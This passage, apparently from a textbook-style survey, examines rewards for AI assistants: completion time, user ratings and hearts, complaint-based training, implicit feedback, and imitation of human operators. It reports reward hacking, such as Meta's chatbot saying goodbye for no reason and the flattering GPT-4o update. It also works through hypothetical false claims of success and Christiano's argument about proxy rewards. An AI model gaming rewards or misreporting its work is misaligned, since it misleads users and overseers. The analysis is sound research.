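Agents can also shorten a call by transferring it to a colleague. In *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021) model an agent who tries one solution after another and decides after each failure whether to continue or transfer the caller. The agent earns a reward for each solved problem and may incur a penalty for each transfer. There is no penalty for time, but the agent can't earn rewards from the next caller while still helping the current one.

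A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a solved call earns 1 point. The first attempt takes two minutes and works 60% of the time, and the second takes ten minutes and always works. If other callers are always waiting, an agent who transfers every caller after a failed first attempt earns 0.6 points every two minutes, or 0.30 a minute. An agent who always makes the second attempt spends an average of six minutes per call (2 + 0.4 × 10) and earns 0.17 points a minute. The agent therefore earns more by transferring four in ten callers, even though a second attempt would have solved their problems. Making the second attempt would earn more only if each transfer carried a penalty of more than two-thirds of a point.

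An AI assistant can usually serve many users at once, so one long session doesn't keep the others waiting. Its developer therefore has less reason to penalize completion time for other users' sake, and a time penalty copied from a call centre would probably be too large.

ICMI's *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*, an article in a trade publication for contact centres, describes how a mid-sized US bank changed its scoring of call-centre agents to discourage transfers. Each call started with 80 points. An agent could earn up to 20 more by finishing in less than 85% of the average handle time for that kind of call, and lost 20 for transferring it. A quick solution could therefore earn 100 points and a slow transfer earned 60, but a quick transfer could earn 80, the same as a slow solution.

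For calls about access to online banking, the median agent's transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. Other changes at the bank may have contributed, and a lower transfer rate doesn't establish that agents solved more problems. Hathaway and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments, in which people facing a transfer penalty reduced their transfers by more than the size of the penalty justified. A model trained to maximise the reward may not overreact in the same way, so the figures for people are a poor guide to how much its behaviour would change.

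Leaving time out of the reward also has drawbacks. *Making the Right Call* (2025) examines a call centre that introduced individual bonuses for quality. The bonuses improved the quality of highly skilled agents' work without making their calls longer. Less skilled agents spent significantly more time on each call, but their quality did not improve.

### What the clock gets right

Completion time is easy to record because the log already contains it, even for sessions the user never rates. It is also hard to influence by flattery, since a warm closing message may raise a rating but can't shorten the session. A false claim of success can still end the measurement early, so completion time is only as reliable as the test for whether the task is complete.

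A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how badly people can judge the time a tool saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and completed 246 of them. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time.

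Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. But the times they recorded were 19% longer with AI. If Cursor had asked these users whether its product saved them time, they would, on average, have wrongly said yes. The programmers recorded their own times, so the times weren't fully independent of their opinions, but Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with other measures of time.

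The trial also shows why a developer should choose carefully which time to measure. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, programmers who could use AI spent only about 4% of their time waiting for it to respond. If nothing else had changed, instant replies would have removed roughly a quarter of the slowdown. The programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written, and rewarding low latency would not reduce that time.

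Differences between tasks can also distort comparisons of completion time. Without adjustment, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. The estimate fell to 19% after the researchers allowed for how long the programmers had expected each task to take, because the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. A reward based on raw minutes would similarly give an assistant credit for receiving easy requests. The bank's scorecard partly avoided this by comparing each call with the average for its type.

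These results apply to early-2025 tools and to experts working on code they knew well. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on completion time in either group.

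METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. METR thinks AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

### Background work, welcome slowness and later repairs

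In the second experiment, some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent handled their task, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken them. Elapsed time overstates how much of the user's time such work takes. Suppose a user asks in the evening for a report on hotels and wants it by morning. If the assistant works for three hours while the user sleeps, a penalty of 1 point per minute adds up to 180 points against a bonus of 20, so the policy would score higher by handing in something hasty or not starting at all. The developer could instead penalize only the user's active time, or only minutes after the deadline. The computing time still costs the developer money, but that is separate from the user's time.

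Users sometimes prefer the slower option even when they are present. Singh and colleagues note that some callers like a system to confirm details often, even when it doesn't need to, because this reassures them that the system has understood. In METR's first trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor after the study, although AI had slowed the group down on average. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted slower work because it was easier. A per-minute penalty counts time as a loss even when it makes the work easier or when a student spends it understanding an answer.

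Saving time on tasks also doesn't guarantee that people get more useful work done. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more value it helped them produce. The median answer was three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected a gap because people take on less important tasks that AI makes quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. The answers are self-reported, the sample wasn't random, and METR suspects that the answers may be too high.

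A reward that includes a bonus for each task can encourage a similar shift towards small jobs. With a bonus of 20 points and a penalty of 1 point per minute, one ten-minute task earns 10 points. If the assistant persuades the user to split it into five two-minute requests, the same work earns 90. Becker and colleagues limited this problem in their trial by having programmers define each task before it was randomly assigned.

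The developer also has to decide whether to count time spent on repairs. In METR's first trial, the recorded time included changes that programmers made after a colleague had reviewed their work. These took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. In session B, the assistant took three minutes to book the wrong day. If the user later spends 40 minutes on the phone getting the airline to correct the ticket, the total time is 43 minutes, and the reward falls from 17 under the lax test to −23, even if the user ends up with the right flight. The assistant's log does not include the phone call, so the developer would have to ask the user about it.

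## User satisfaction as a reward

Only the user knows about that phone call and much else that isn't in the log, such as whether the new flight leaves uncomfortably early or the assistant's questions were irritating. A developer can try to account for all of this at once by rewarding the assistant for satisfying the user.

"Satisfaction" can mean a user's feeling, the rating they give, or the rating a model predicts they would give. Feelings can't be logged, so training uses the rating or the prediction, and either can differ from the feeling. Suppose the user in session A is delighted with the flight but gives 4 out of 5 because they never give anyone a 5. A reward model that has learned from other users that quick, cheerful confirmations earn high ratings might predict 3.9 for session A and 4.9 for session D. In session D, all three match because the user believes the flight has moved.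 Satisfaction depends on what the user knows, so even a perfect measure of it would give session D a high score.

### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and silence

Explicit feedback comes only from users who choose to give it. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from a software vendor's blog that 1–3% of users do so, and adds that these users often hold extreme opinions. Requests for feedback can also annoy users and so damage the experience the developer wants to measure, as *A Data-driven Approach to Estimate User Satisfaction in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2021) points out.

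Implicit feedback is plentiful because it comes from whatever users do after a reply, such as rephrasing the request, copying the answer or leaving. But the developer has to decide what each action means. A user who rephrases a request may be correcting the assistant or may have changed their mind. Researchers also differ on which feedback counts as implicit. Han and colleagues use the term for the hearts that users add on Meta's chatbot, although feedback given on purpose is normally called explicit.

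If pleased and displeased users leave ratings at different rates, the ratings are biased, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias. Suppose 1,000 people use the flight assistant, and 800 of them are pleased. If 1% of the pleased users and 5% of the displeased ones leave a rating, the developer receives 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, and concludes that 44% of users are pleased. A million users would give the same percentage. The assistant can also change who responds. If it learns to ask for a rating whenever a user says thank you, and 5% of the pleased users now respond, the share of positive ratings rises to 80%, even though users are no happier than before.

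### PARADISE: fitting a formula to ratings

One way to deal with scarce ratings is to collect them in an experiment, fit a formula to what they depend on, and use that formula as the reward. Walker, Litman and colleagues developed this approach for spoken dialogue systems in *PARADISE* (1997). They wanted a way to settle comparisons such as an earlier one between two train-timetable services. One service asked callers to confirm each detail and succeeded more often, but its calls took about twice as long. The researchers comparing them couldn't tell whether the higher success rate or the shorter calls mattered more.

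PARADISE uses callers' ratings to decide. It scores each call with this formula:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns, the elapsed time or the number of times the system misunderstood. The function N subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which puts minutes and misunderstandings on the same scale. A linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict callers' reported satisfaction.

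Task success is the share of details, such as the departure city, that the system and the caller got right, with a correction for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details a service gets right, and P(E) is the share it would get right by chance. In the framework's worked example, which uses invented data, the two train services get 79.5% and 59% of details right. Each would get 7.9% right by chance, so κ is 0.777 for the first and 0.555 for the second.

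The weights set the trade-off between task success and elapsed time, as the bonus and the penalty per minute do in a reward for completion time. If α is 0.4 and the weight on elapsed time is 0.2, one standard deviation of extra task success offsets two standard deviations of extra time. With a time penalty, the developer chooses this trade-off, whereas PARADISE estimates it from users' ratings.

Walker, Fromer and Narayanan (1998), in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies*, used the fitted formula to train ELVIS, a system that read people's email to them over the phone. AT&T interns and MIT graduate students held 232 conversations with it. In a typical task, they had to find a message from Kim and learn the time and place of a meeting. After each task they filled in what they had learned, which was used to measure task success. They also answered a survey that produced a satisfaction score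 from 0 to 33.

The team used the formula to score each conversation and gave the score as a reward at the end. They then applied Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each choice eventually leads to. ELVIS could either lead the caller step by step or let the caller take control. After 108 conversations, the estimated value of leading was 0.249 and that of letting the caller lead was −0.174. Reading the first matching message aloud at once also had a higher estimated value than asking the caller to choose. The team suggests that this did callers little harm because they could interrupt. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2011) describes a further experiment that trained ELVIS on 219 conversations and tested the learned strategy on 18 more, too few to detect a modest improvement.

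The formula assumes that each penalised factor has a constant effect, so the tenth minute of a call does as much harm as the first. It also treats correlations as causes. Callers who often hear "Sorry, I didn't understand" may give low ratings because the system keeps mishearing them. If the formula penalises the apologies, a policy can score higher by acting on a guess instead of apologising, which leaves the callers worse off.

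The weights depend on who took part and how the calls went. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, task success had no significant effect on satisfaction, because callers completed the task in 33 of 36 cases, which left few failures to compare with the successes. A developer who dropped task success from the formula for that reason would not directly reward the assistant for completing tasks. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, which applied PARADISE to the TOOT system, task success was the second most important predictor, after speech recognition accuracy and ahead of elapsed time.

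Users' experience with a system also affects how they rate it. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems (2019)* reports that a PARADISE formula fitted to novices' calls couldn't predict the ratings of experienced users. The ELVIS team had warned that preferences might change as users gained experience. A developer would therefore have to keep collecting ratings and refitting the formula as users became familiar with the assistant.

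### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's chatbot had far more users than ELVIS, and Meta could collect their reactions during ordinary use. Han and colleagues chose hearts as the signal because they had a clear meaning, were numerous enough overall, and correlated with users coming back. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. Each rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying (an odds ratio of 1.08). The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs up and 0.93 for thumbs down. If 40% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 42% stay.

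This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, because users who already like the chatbot may both send more hearts and return more often. Ten percentage points is also a very large change, since only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart.

Besides being scarce, hearts have the difficulty that users see only one reply at a time, while reward models normally learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked by an annotator. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues split up the pairs in a public dataset and trained a reward model on only one reply from each, marked good or bad. This model was only 3% less accurate at picking the better reply than one trained on pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

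#### What the 0.95 correlation establishes

The team then checked whether the reward model could predict real users' reactions. For each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they averaged the predicted chance of a heart across its replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had recorded when it tested the versions on live users, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

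This is good evidence that the model can predict which version of the chatbot will receive more hearts, so Meta can use it to screen new versions before release. The figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten versions, and a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 0.80 to 0.99. The model is less accurate on individual replies. Given one reply that received a heart and one that didn't, it ranks the first higher 85% of the time.

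The correlation compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, so it doesn't show whether hearts measure satisfaction. It also comes from versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't directly trained to earn hearts. Training reinforces whatever raises the prediction, including habits that were too rare in the earlier versions to affect the correlation. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

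#### More hearts and more goodbyes

For the training experiment, the team built three versions of the chatbot from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each version wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. The score gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, both rated by reward models trained on expert annotations. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to a version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

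| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The aggressive version's result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although many came from the same users.

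Han and colleagues write that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the aggressive version, which had that gain, also had a 16% fall in helpfulness by their figures, compared with 4% for the moderate version. The falls in helpfulness are hard to interpret as percentages because the scale has no natural zero. On the scale such reward models usually use, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions.

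Training on users' heart reactions mostly changed the chatbot's manner. Its replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A cheerful manner can turn into flattery, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Tone is a small part of what users need from an assistant that books flights, so a reward that mainly affects tone would do little to improve the bookings.

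The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because people often add a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The aggressive version began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye in reply after reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Asking fewer questions would be a problem for an assistant that needs to ask for a booking reference.

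Han and colleagues call the goodbyes reward hacking, but the reward model had correctly predicted that the aggressive version would receive the most hearts. Better predictions would therefore not have solved the problem, which came partly from choosing hearts as the target. The team suggests rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. This should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at every turn, though they had not yet tested it.

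### Learning from complaints

Developers can learn what users liked from the hearts they give, but users complain more often than they praise. In WildFeedback, a dataset of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, about 12% contain signs of dissatisfaction and 5% contain signs of satisfaction. GPT-4 predicted these labels using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs up or down ratings.

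Wang, Li and colleagues designed DRIFT to use the complaints. It treats the reply that the user complained about as a bad example, and has the model in training write a new reply, which serves as the good example. In the main version, the model can read the complaint and an instruction to improve before it writes the new reply. Training then minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

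Here x is the conversation, y⁺ is the new reply and y⁻ is the one that drew the complaint. π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy for comparison. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the difference. The loss falls when the new reply becomes more likely relative to the old one. The model then writes more replies and the process repeats.

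After two rounds of training on the complaints, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test made from difficult requests by real users, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on another test, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. With a correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain.

It is also unclear how much the users' complaints contributed. The team ran DRIFT on a second dataset, with GPT-4's scores of the replies but no user complaints. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.9 on WildBench, and a larger one reached 59.3, slightly above its best score with real complaints (58.4). The method therefore works about as well without users' feedback. DRIFT also does not check that the new reply is better than the old one. If a user complained because a flight was full, a reply that invents a free seat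 would count as the good example.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion about the same kind of data. They studied two large collections of conversations, WildChat (the source of WildFeedback) and LMSYS, and found that the feedback helped explain when and why users respond to a reply. They then tested whether using the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, improved a model more than using only whether the feedback was positive or negative. Using the content helped on MTBench, a set of short questions people wrote for testing, but not on the longer and more complex questions in WildBench.

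A complaint can tell a developer a lot about a user and still be a poor guide to training. For example, a user who says "make it shorter" may be reading on a phone. The original reply might have been ideal for someone else with the same question, and a model that learns to avoid it would serve that person worse. DRIFT's gains on WildBench don't refute this, since DRIFT achieved similar gains without real complaints.

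### Correcting for users who say nothing

Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart as 0. This was reasonable for predicting hearts, but for predicting satisfaction it counts every pleased but silent user as displeased. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, call this a lack of definite negative examples. They add that some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction. For instance, users often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good reply in a chat.

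Their method, ImplicitRM, separates liking a reply from acting on it. Let p be the chance that the user likes the reply and t the chance that the user is in a position to act on that opinion, for example by copying the reply. The developer sees a copy only when both are true, so the chance of a copy is p × t. If the user doesn't copy the reply, the chance that they liked it anyway is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

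Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of chat replies, but copy 60% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat replies they like. An uncopied factual answer still has a 62% chance of being one the user liked. For an uncopied chat reply the chance is 79%, so the lack of a copy is almost no evidence that the user disliked it. ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate p, the chance that a user likes a reply, and another to estimate t, the chance that a user copies a reply they like. It uses both estimates to set how much each uncopied reply counts as a bad example.

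The same formula may explain why Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye. Rewarding hearts rewards the product of p and t, which an assistant can raise by making users more likely to react, even if they like the reply no more than before. A farewell may have this effect because users tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation.

Separating p from t is difficult because the log shows only their product. If users copy 40% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 80% of those answers and copy half of the ones they like, or like half and copy 80% of the ones they like. The proof that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, and a developer can't confirm that from logs of copying alone. The developer could check by asking a random sample of users whether they liked the reply, provided that most of them answered.

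The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known ratings. They hid some of the positive ratings to simulate users who like a reply but don't react to it, then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model could explain. Counting silence as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation, while ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%. The best existing method came within 3 to 5 percentage points of ImplicitRM each time, so most of the improvement comes from correcting for silence in some way, rather than from ImplicitRM's particular method. The correction helped most when few users acted on their opinions, which is usual in real products. However, the researchers assumed that users copy only replies they like, whereas a programmer may copy a faulty line of code to ask a colleague what is wrong with it.

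### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

A developer can also combine several actions to estimate how the user felt. Li and colleagues do this by modelling patience. They assume that a user starts with a patience budget that depends on the task, and that each turn uses some of it up. The user leaves when the task is complete or the patience runs out:

budget + sum of turn costs ≥ 0 if the task succeeded, and < 0 if it failed

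The turn costs are negative numbers, and the method searches for budgets and costs that fit these conditions across many conversations. A clumsy question with a cost of -4 might be tolerable in a ticket booking with a budget of 10, but would make the user abandon an attempt to set an alarm with a budget of 3. Each turn gets its own cost, so a developer can use the costs as rewards instead of giving every turn in a session the same score. However, the method requires data on whether the task succeeded, and it would count a user who left to answer the door as having lost patience.

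In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. A user who clicks a result and spends more than 30 seconds on the page may be there because the overview failed to answer the question or because it made them curious to read more, so the click alone doesn't show whether the overview satisfied them.

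Their system, STaRS, gives a language model the query, the overview, the pages the user saw or opened, the time spent on each and the user's next query. The model first classifies each action as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, and then predicts a rating from 1 to 5. The team trained it with reinforcement learning on users' ratings from a pop-up questionnaire. The reward was 1 for an exact prediction and fell by 0.25 for each point of error. The model received a further reward when its classifications of important actions matched those of a stronger language model, so a correct rating based on faulty classifications scored lower.

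On 1,318 searches from a commercial search engine, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings and were off by 1.08 points on average. The best competing method had a correlation of about 0.41. Errors of this size would partly cancel out when a company compares two versions of its overviews across many searches, but they make the score for any single search unreliable. The ratings came only from people who answered the pop-up, so the model may have learned the habits of an unusual group.

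The team leaves using the predictions as a reward to future work. That would be a harder test, because the assistant could then influence the behaviour that STaRS uses to predict satisfaction. For example, if users who click on nothing are usually satisfied, an overview could score well by discouraging clicks, whether or not its answer was correct.

### What only the user knows

The strongest argument for using satisfaction as a reward, despite its noise, is that users have aims that neither paid annotators nor checks of the end state can detect. Two people might both ask the flight assistant for a Tuesday morning flight, one because she has to reach a funeral by noon and the other because he wants to sleep late. An 11 o'clock departure would pass the same check of the booking record for both, and an annotator who read the two identical requests would have no reason to score them differently.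 Only the users' reactions would show that the flight suited only the person who wanted to sleep late. Over many sessions, a reward for satisfaction could teach the assistant to ask when the user needs to arrive, even if the developer had never thought of this.

Han and colleagues make a similar argument, saying that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of users. Li and colleagues write that only users can observe or judge their own experience. The title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a similar claim about language models that act as judges.

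The research on AI overviews gives this argument some support. Automatic measures of whether an overview was faithful to its sources correlated with users' ratings at less than 0.1. When the team tested STaRS's step-by-step reasoning on a general-purpose language model without further training, the correlation with users' ratings was 0.41. It fell to 0.35 without the information about users' behaviour. Users' behaviour therefore provided some information about their satisfaction beyond what was in the question and the answer, though the difference is modest.

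The argument is most convincing when users can see the result for themselves, such as the wording of an email or the layout of a report. It is weaker in cases like session B, where the user knows better than any annotator why they need to fly on Tuesday but rates the assistant 5 even though it booked the wrong day.

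## Imitating human operators, compared with rewarding outcomes

A careful human operator would probably have avoided the mistake in session B by reading the new booking back to the user before confirming it. A developer with records of operators at work can train the assistant to copy that habit, without relying on a rating, a booking check or a clock.

### The imitation loss

The log of an operator's session contains a series of situations and the action the operator took in each. Imitation trains the model to minimise

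L(θ) = −Σ log π(a* | s)

Here, s is a situation, a* is the operator's recorded action, and the sum runs over every step in the log. The loss falls as the model gives the recorded actions a higher probability. Suppose the booking tool returned an error and the operator told the customer about it. The loss for that step is 0.36 if the model gave this reply a 70% probability, and 1.20 if it gave 30%. Researchers call the method *behaviour cloning*, and developers of language models usually call it supervised fine-tuning.

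Lowering the loss moves the weights in the direction ∇ log π(a* | s), which is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for everything the operator did. An operator's mistake therefore counts for as much as an operator's best work. Suppose that 90 of 100 operators who saw the error admitted it, and 10 told the customer that the change had gone through. If p is the model's probability of admitting the failure, its average loss is

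−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.9. The trained model makes the false claim to one customer in ten, just as the operators did. A reward that penalised false claims would keep pushing that share towards zero, and a reward based on ratings could push it towards 100%.

### What operators' logs contain and leave out

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that demonstrating a task is often easier than designing a reward for it. Most operators would ask before booking a much more expensive flight, even though a reward that checked only the date and time would accept the booking. They also apologise when a customer is upset and avoid repeating a card number in full. The recorded actions already include these norms, so nobody has to write them down.

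Operators' records also contain their bad habits. At the Israeli bank, some agents hung up on customers, and a model trained on the bank's call records would learn to hang up at about the same rate. T-Tech, which built the referral-programme assistant, limited this problem by giving credit only for matching the correct information that operators had given customers.

The log also leaves out what the operator knew or did outside the recorded system. Suppose operators waive the change fee in a fifth of sessions, always after a supervisor agrees by phone. If nothing in the log distinguishes those sessions from the rest, the loss is lowest when the model waives the fee in a random fifth of sessions. An operator who writes "I've just checked with the airline" may also have done so by phone, and a model that can't make calls can learn to write the same sentence without checking anything.

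AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a related problem in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. In one form of imitation, a model learns to distinguish a person's play in a video game from an agent's, and the agent learns to fool that model. Suppose people sometimes collect a star and the agent can't learn how. The model may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. The agent then tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human score by other means. Christiano's remedy is for the person to demonstrate only what the agent can copy, which here means no longer collecting stars. For the flight assistant, this would mean recording operators who use only the assistant's own tools.

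### How small errors compound

The loss measures the model only in situations that operators encountered. Suppose the flight assistant opens the booking of another passenger with the same surname. Skilled operators rarely make this mistake, so the log has few examples of anyone correcting it, and the assistant's next action is more likely to be wrong too.

The classic bound on the damage adds up the worst case. Suppose a session has H steps, each worth up to 1 point, and the model departs from what the operator would do with probability ε at each step. If it first departs at step h, it can lose at most the H − h + 1 points that are left. Adding this up over all the steps gives

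expected loss ≤ ε[H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

With ε at 1%, a ten-step session loses at most 0.55 points out of 10, and a forty-step session at most 8.2 out of 40. Making the session four times as long therefore makes the possible loss about fifteen times as large. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake. If the model recovered immediately and each departure lost only one point, the maximum losses would be 0.1 and 0.4 points.

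Foster and colleagues show that the bound can be too pessimistic. The older analysis counts wrong actions one step at a time, whereas the log loss, added up over a session, measures how probable the model makes the whole recorded session. They assume that the operator always does the same thing in the same situation, that the model uses the same weights at every step, and that it is capable of representing the operator's policy exactly. After n recorded sessions, the model's shortfall is then at most of the order of

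R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward a session can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. The length of the session matters only through R. If the flight assistant earns 1 point for a completed booking, R is 1 for a session of any length. If it can earn a point at every step, R equals H and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length, not to its square. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. The results for generating text were mostly similar but less clear.

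Company logs don't fit these assumptions well, because operators differ and the same operator may handle the same request differently on another day. For experts who vary in this way, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can return when every step carries a reward. They also acknowledge that imitation is often unstable in practice, for reasons that existing theory doesn't capture.

### Asking operators for corrections

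A developer can fill the gaps in the log by collecting expert corrections to the assistant's own mistakes. In DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the model handles sessions itself, and an expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these examples to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats the process. If the assistant opens the wrong passenger's booking, the log then includes an example of how an operator would recover from that mistake.

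The benefit of corrections depends on how much one wrong action loses when an expert takes over immediately afterwards. Researchers call the largest such loss μ. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) summarises the theory, in which corrections replace the H² in the bound with μH. If a wrong action never loses more than 2 points, and the model still makes mistakes in 1% of the situations it reaches, a forty-step session loses at most 0.8 points instead of 8.2. Opening the wrong booking loses little because the assistant can close it again. Corrections offer much less protection against mistakes that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, corrections are no better than copying the log.

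In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) tested corrections and rewards on an assistant that books cinema tickets. The assistant first learned to imitate 100,000 dialogues between a rule-based agent and a simulated user, reworded by real people. On recorded test dialogues, it got every detail of the user's request right 84.6% of the time. When it held the conversation itself, with a simulated user whose phrasing was partly new, this fell to 50.5%. The team then had an expert correct the assistant's record of what the user wanted after every turn. After 500 corrected dialogues, accuracy rose to 67.5%. The new phrasing caused some of the earlier drop, so the figures don't show how much came from compounding error.

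Correcting the assistant at every turn takes a lot of human effort, so the team switched to a reward that needed only one judgement per dialogue. A successful booking earned 15 points, and each turn subtracted 1. The success rate rose further, and it was highest when corrections had come first. An assistant that went straight from imitation to rewards had the shortest successful dialogues because it had learned to handle easy requests but still failed the harder ones, which take more turns. An assistant trained on rewards alone still had a very low success rate after 10,000 dialogues.

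Paid judges then read 100 dialogues from each of three versions and rated every turn from 1 (frustrating) to 5 (the best way to help). The average was 3.99 after imitation of the recorded dialogues, 4.38 after corrections and 4.60 after rewards. Each version kept all the training of the one before it, so the ratings show that rewards added something to imitation, but not that rewards alone would have been better. The judges were also rating a program's conversations rather than trying to get tickets themselves.

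### Christiano's argument about a personal assistant

The choice between imitation and rewards also affects how badly an assistant could go wrong. Christiano's argument about this concerns a personal assistant that writes emails and schedules meetings, and it assumes that the assistant could learn to do the job far better than any person. The argument has four premises:

1. An assistant that learns from rewards for the consequences of its actions can find policies better than any human's.
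2. Nobody can specify everything users care about, so the reward is a proxy, and the policy that scores highest on a nearly correct proxy could be disastrous.
3. An assistant that imitates people stays within the range of known human behaviour, which greatly reduces that risk.
4. For the same reason, it can't do much better than the people it imitates.

So a developer has to trade capability against safety. Options in between include rewarding each action according to how reasonable a person finds it, without looking at its later consequences.

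Games provide the clearest evidence that training with rewards can take a system beyond human skill. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. But the result of a game is exact, and the program can play as many games as its developer can afford. User outcomes arrive more slowly and are noisier. The modest rise in Composer's lasting edits is an improvement to the product, but it doesn't show whether Composer can surpass expert programmers. The cinema-ticket experiment also suggests that an assistant has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from rewards.

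Deployed assistants are good evidence that rewards are proxies. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, and Composer learned to ask needless questions. Both problems were irritating but not disastrous, and the developers noticed them. These cases neither confirm nor refute the prediction of disaster, which is about much more capable assistants that find policies nobody thought to check for.

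A model trained to imitate human operators is guaranteed to stay within human behaviour only if it copies them perfectly. A real model departs from its examples, and in an unfamiliar situation it may do something no person would. It can also learn operators' bad habits, such as hanging up on customers. Imitation still has an advantage here, because its loss doesn't push a bad habit above the rate at which operators had it, whereas a reward that happens to favour the habit keeps increasing it for as long as training continues.

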